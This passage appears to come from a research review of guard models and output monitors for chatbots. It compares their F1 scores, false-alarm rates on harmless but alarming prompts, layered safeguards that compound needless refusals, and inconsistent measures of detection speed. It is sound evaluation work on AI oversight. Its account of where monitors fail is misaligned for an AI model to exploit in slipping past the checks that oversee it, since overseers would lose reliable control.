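Readers can learn almost nothing from F1 alone about how often a monitor will stop harmless answers. HaloGuard has almost the same F1 on Aegis as on the XSTest answers, but it stops five times as large a share of the harmless answers on Aegis. Its F1 is lowest on WildGuardTest because it misses nearly a third of the harmful answers there, even though it also makes the fewest false stops on that test.

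The last column is too pessimistic as a forecast, because the harmless answers in these collections are mostly about sensitive subjects. A chatbot also writes many recipes and spreadsheet formulas, on which a guard should rarely make a mistake. So a benchmark's false-stop rate doesn't predict the rate in use either. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues instead set thresholds on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so that each classifier refused 0.1% of them. These tests measure how much harm the monitor can still catch when refusals are held to a tolerable level.

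Mishra and colleagues provide an intermediate case, because only 3.56% of their test answers were harmful. When they used five existing classifiers without further training, 5% to 50% of the alarms were correct, depending on the classifier. WildGuard did best, with an F1 of 0.60, compared with an average of 0.81 on the six benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues used. The rarity of harmful answers explains only part of this drop, because the labels also differ. WildGuard's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.7% of the harmless answers. With the same error rates, if one answer in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

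A second monitor can filter out most of such a system's false alarms. Suppose it reviews all 1,089 alarms from the 100,000 answers above, confirms 90% of the correct ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 correct stops and 10 false ones, so 89% of the stops are correct. This assumes that the second monitor does as well on these difficult cases as on ordinary ones. If it has the same weaknesses as the first, it will confirm most of the false alarms.

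### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Several test collections consist of harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Guard models now do well on some of these collections. For example, Arbiter, the guard presented in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flags 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

Results for other guards and collections vary widely. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts went unanswered when a guard model with 8 billion parameters protected the chatbot, but that figure includes the chatbot's own refusals. Those refusals probably don't explain most of the gap between the two papers, because on another set of 100 harmless prompts the chatbot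 refused 8% alone and 26% went unanswered with the guard added. A probe on the chatbot's middle layers raised the rate to 26%, the same as the guard.

Some guards raise more false alarms when a harmless prompt contains more suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. The false-alarm rate of IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard and Google's ShieldGemma raised no false alarms.

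*TRACE* (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about ShieldGemma, which that result seems to favor. It tested 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and answers, and named the ShieldGemma models among those that block large amounts of safe content. Evidently, a guard that isn't triggered by one kind of suspicious wording can still block safe text that contains another kind.

Using several safeguards at once makes needless refusals more common when any one of them can block a request. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the most cautious safeguard left 39% of the 100 harmless prompts unanswered, while 56% went unanswered by at least one of the six. In Anthropic's arrangement, by contrast, an alarm from the probe only triggers a second classifier.

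Most of these tests run the guard on prompts, before the model writes anything. They show which words cause a guard to make mistakes, but they don't measure how often it would wrongly stop an answer in progress, when it has more text to check and many more chances to be wrong.

### Comparisons that can't be made

The shares of harmful answers that remained under each method can't reliably be compared, because the tests used different writing models, prompts and judges. CARE left 4.5%, the reset token 1.5%, and the later models trained to delete passages 1% to 2%, but any of those differences in testing could account for the gaps. In a later test, changing the judge alone moved CARE's result by ten points.

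Detection speed is also hard to compare. SCM's developers measured how much of the answer had been written before the alarm, Qwen3Guard's developers measured whether the alarm came within the first unsafe sentence, and Itkin counted the tokens between the start of a fabrication and the alarm. A monitor could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The cases count false stops differently, whether per token, fact, answer, query or session. Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% and the 12% of laboratory episodes in *SayDo* with an interrupted turn both describe filters on Claude, but the first figure comes from ordinary traffic and the second from tasks designed to be dangerous. *SayDo* counts answers blocked by a provider's filter as refusals, so its overall refusal rates don't separate the model's own refusals from the filter's blocks.

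Thresholds can distort even a comparison on the same data. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark would have raised HaloGuard's average F1 by about three points, more than its lead over the best streaming competitor. An operator, however, has to set a threshold without knowing which kind of request will come next.

Comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable. CARE, for example, compares using the same method constantly with using it only after an alarm. To compare methods from different papers, researchers would have to run them on the same writing model and prompts, with an outside judge. They would also have to set every monitor to stop the same small share of ordinary conversations before counting how much harm each one caught.
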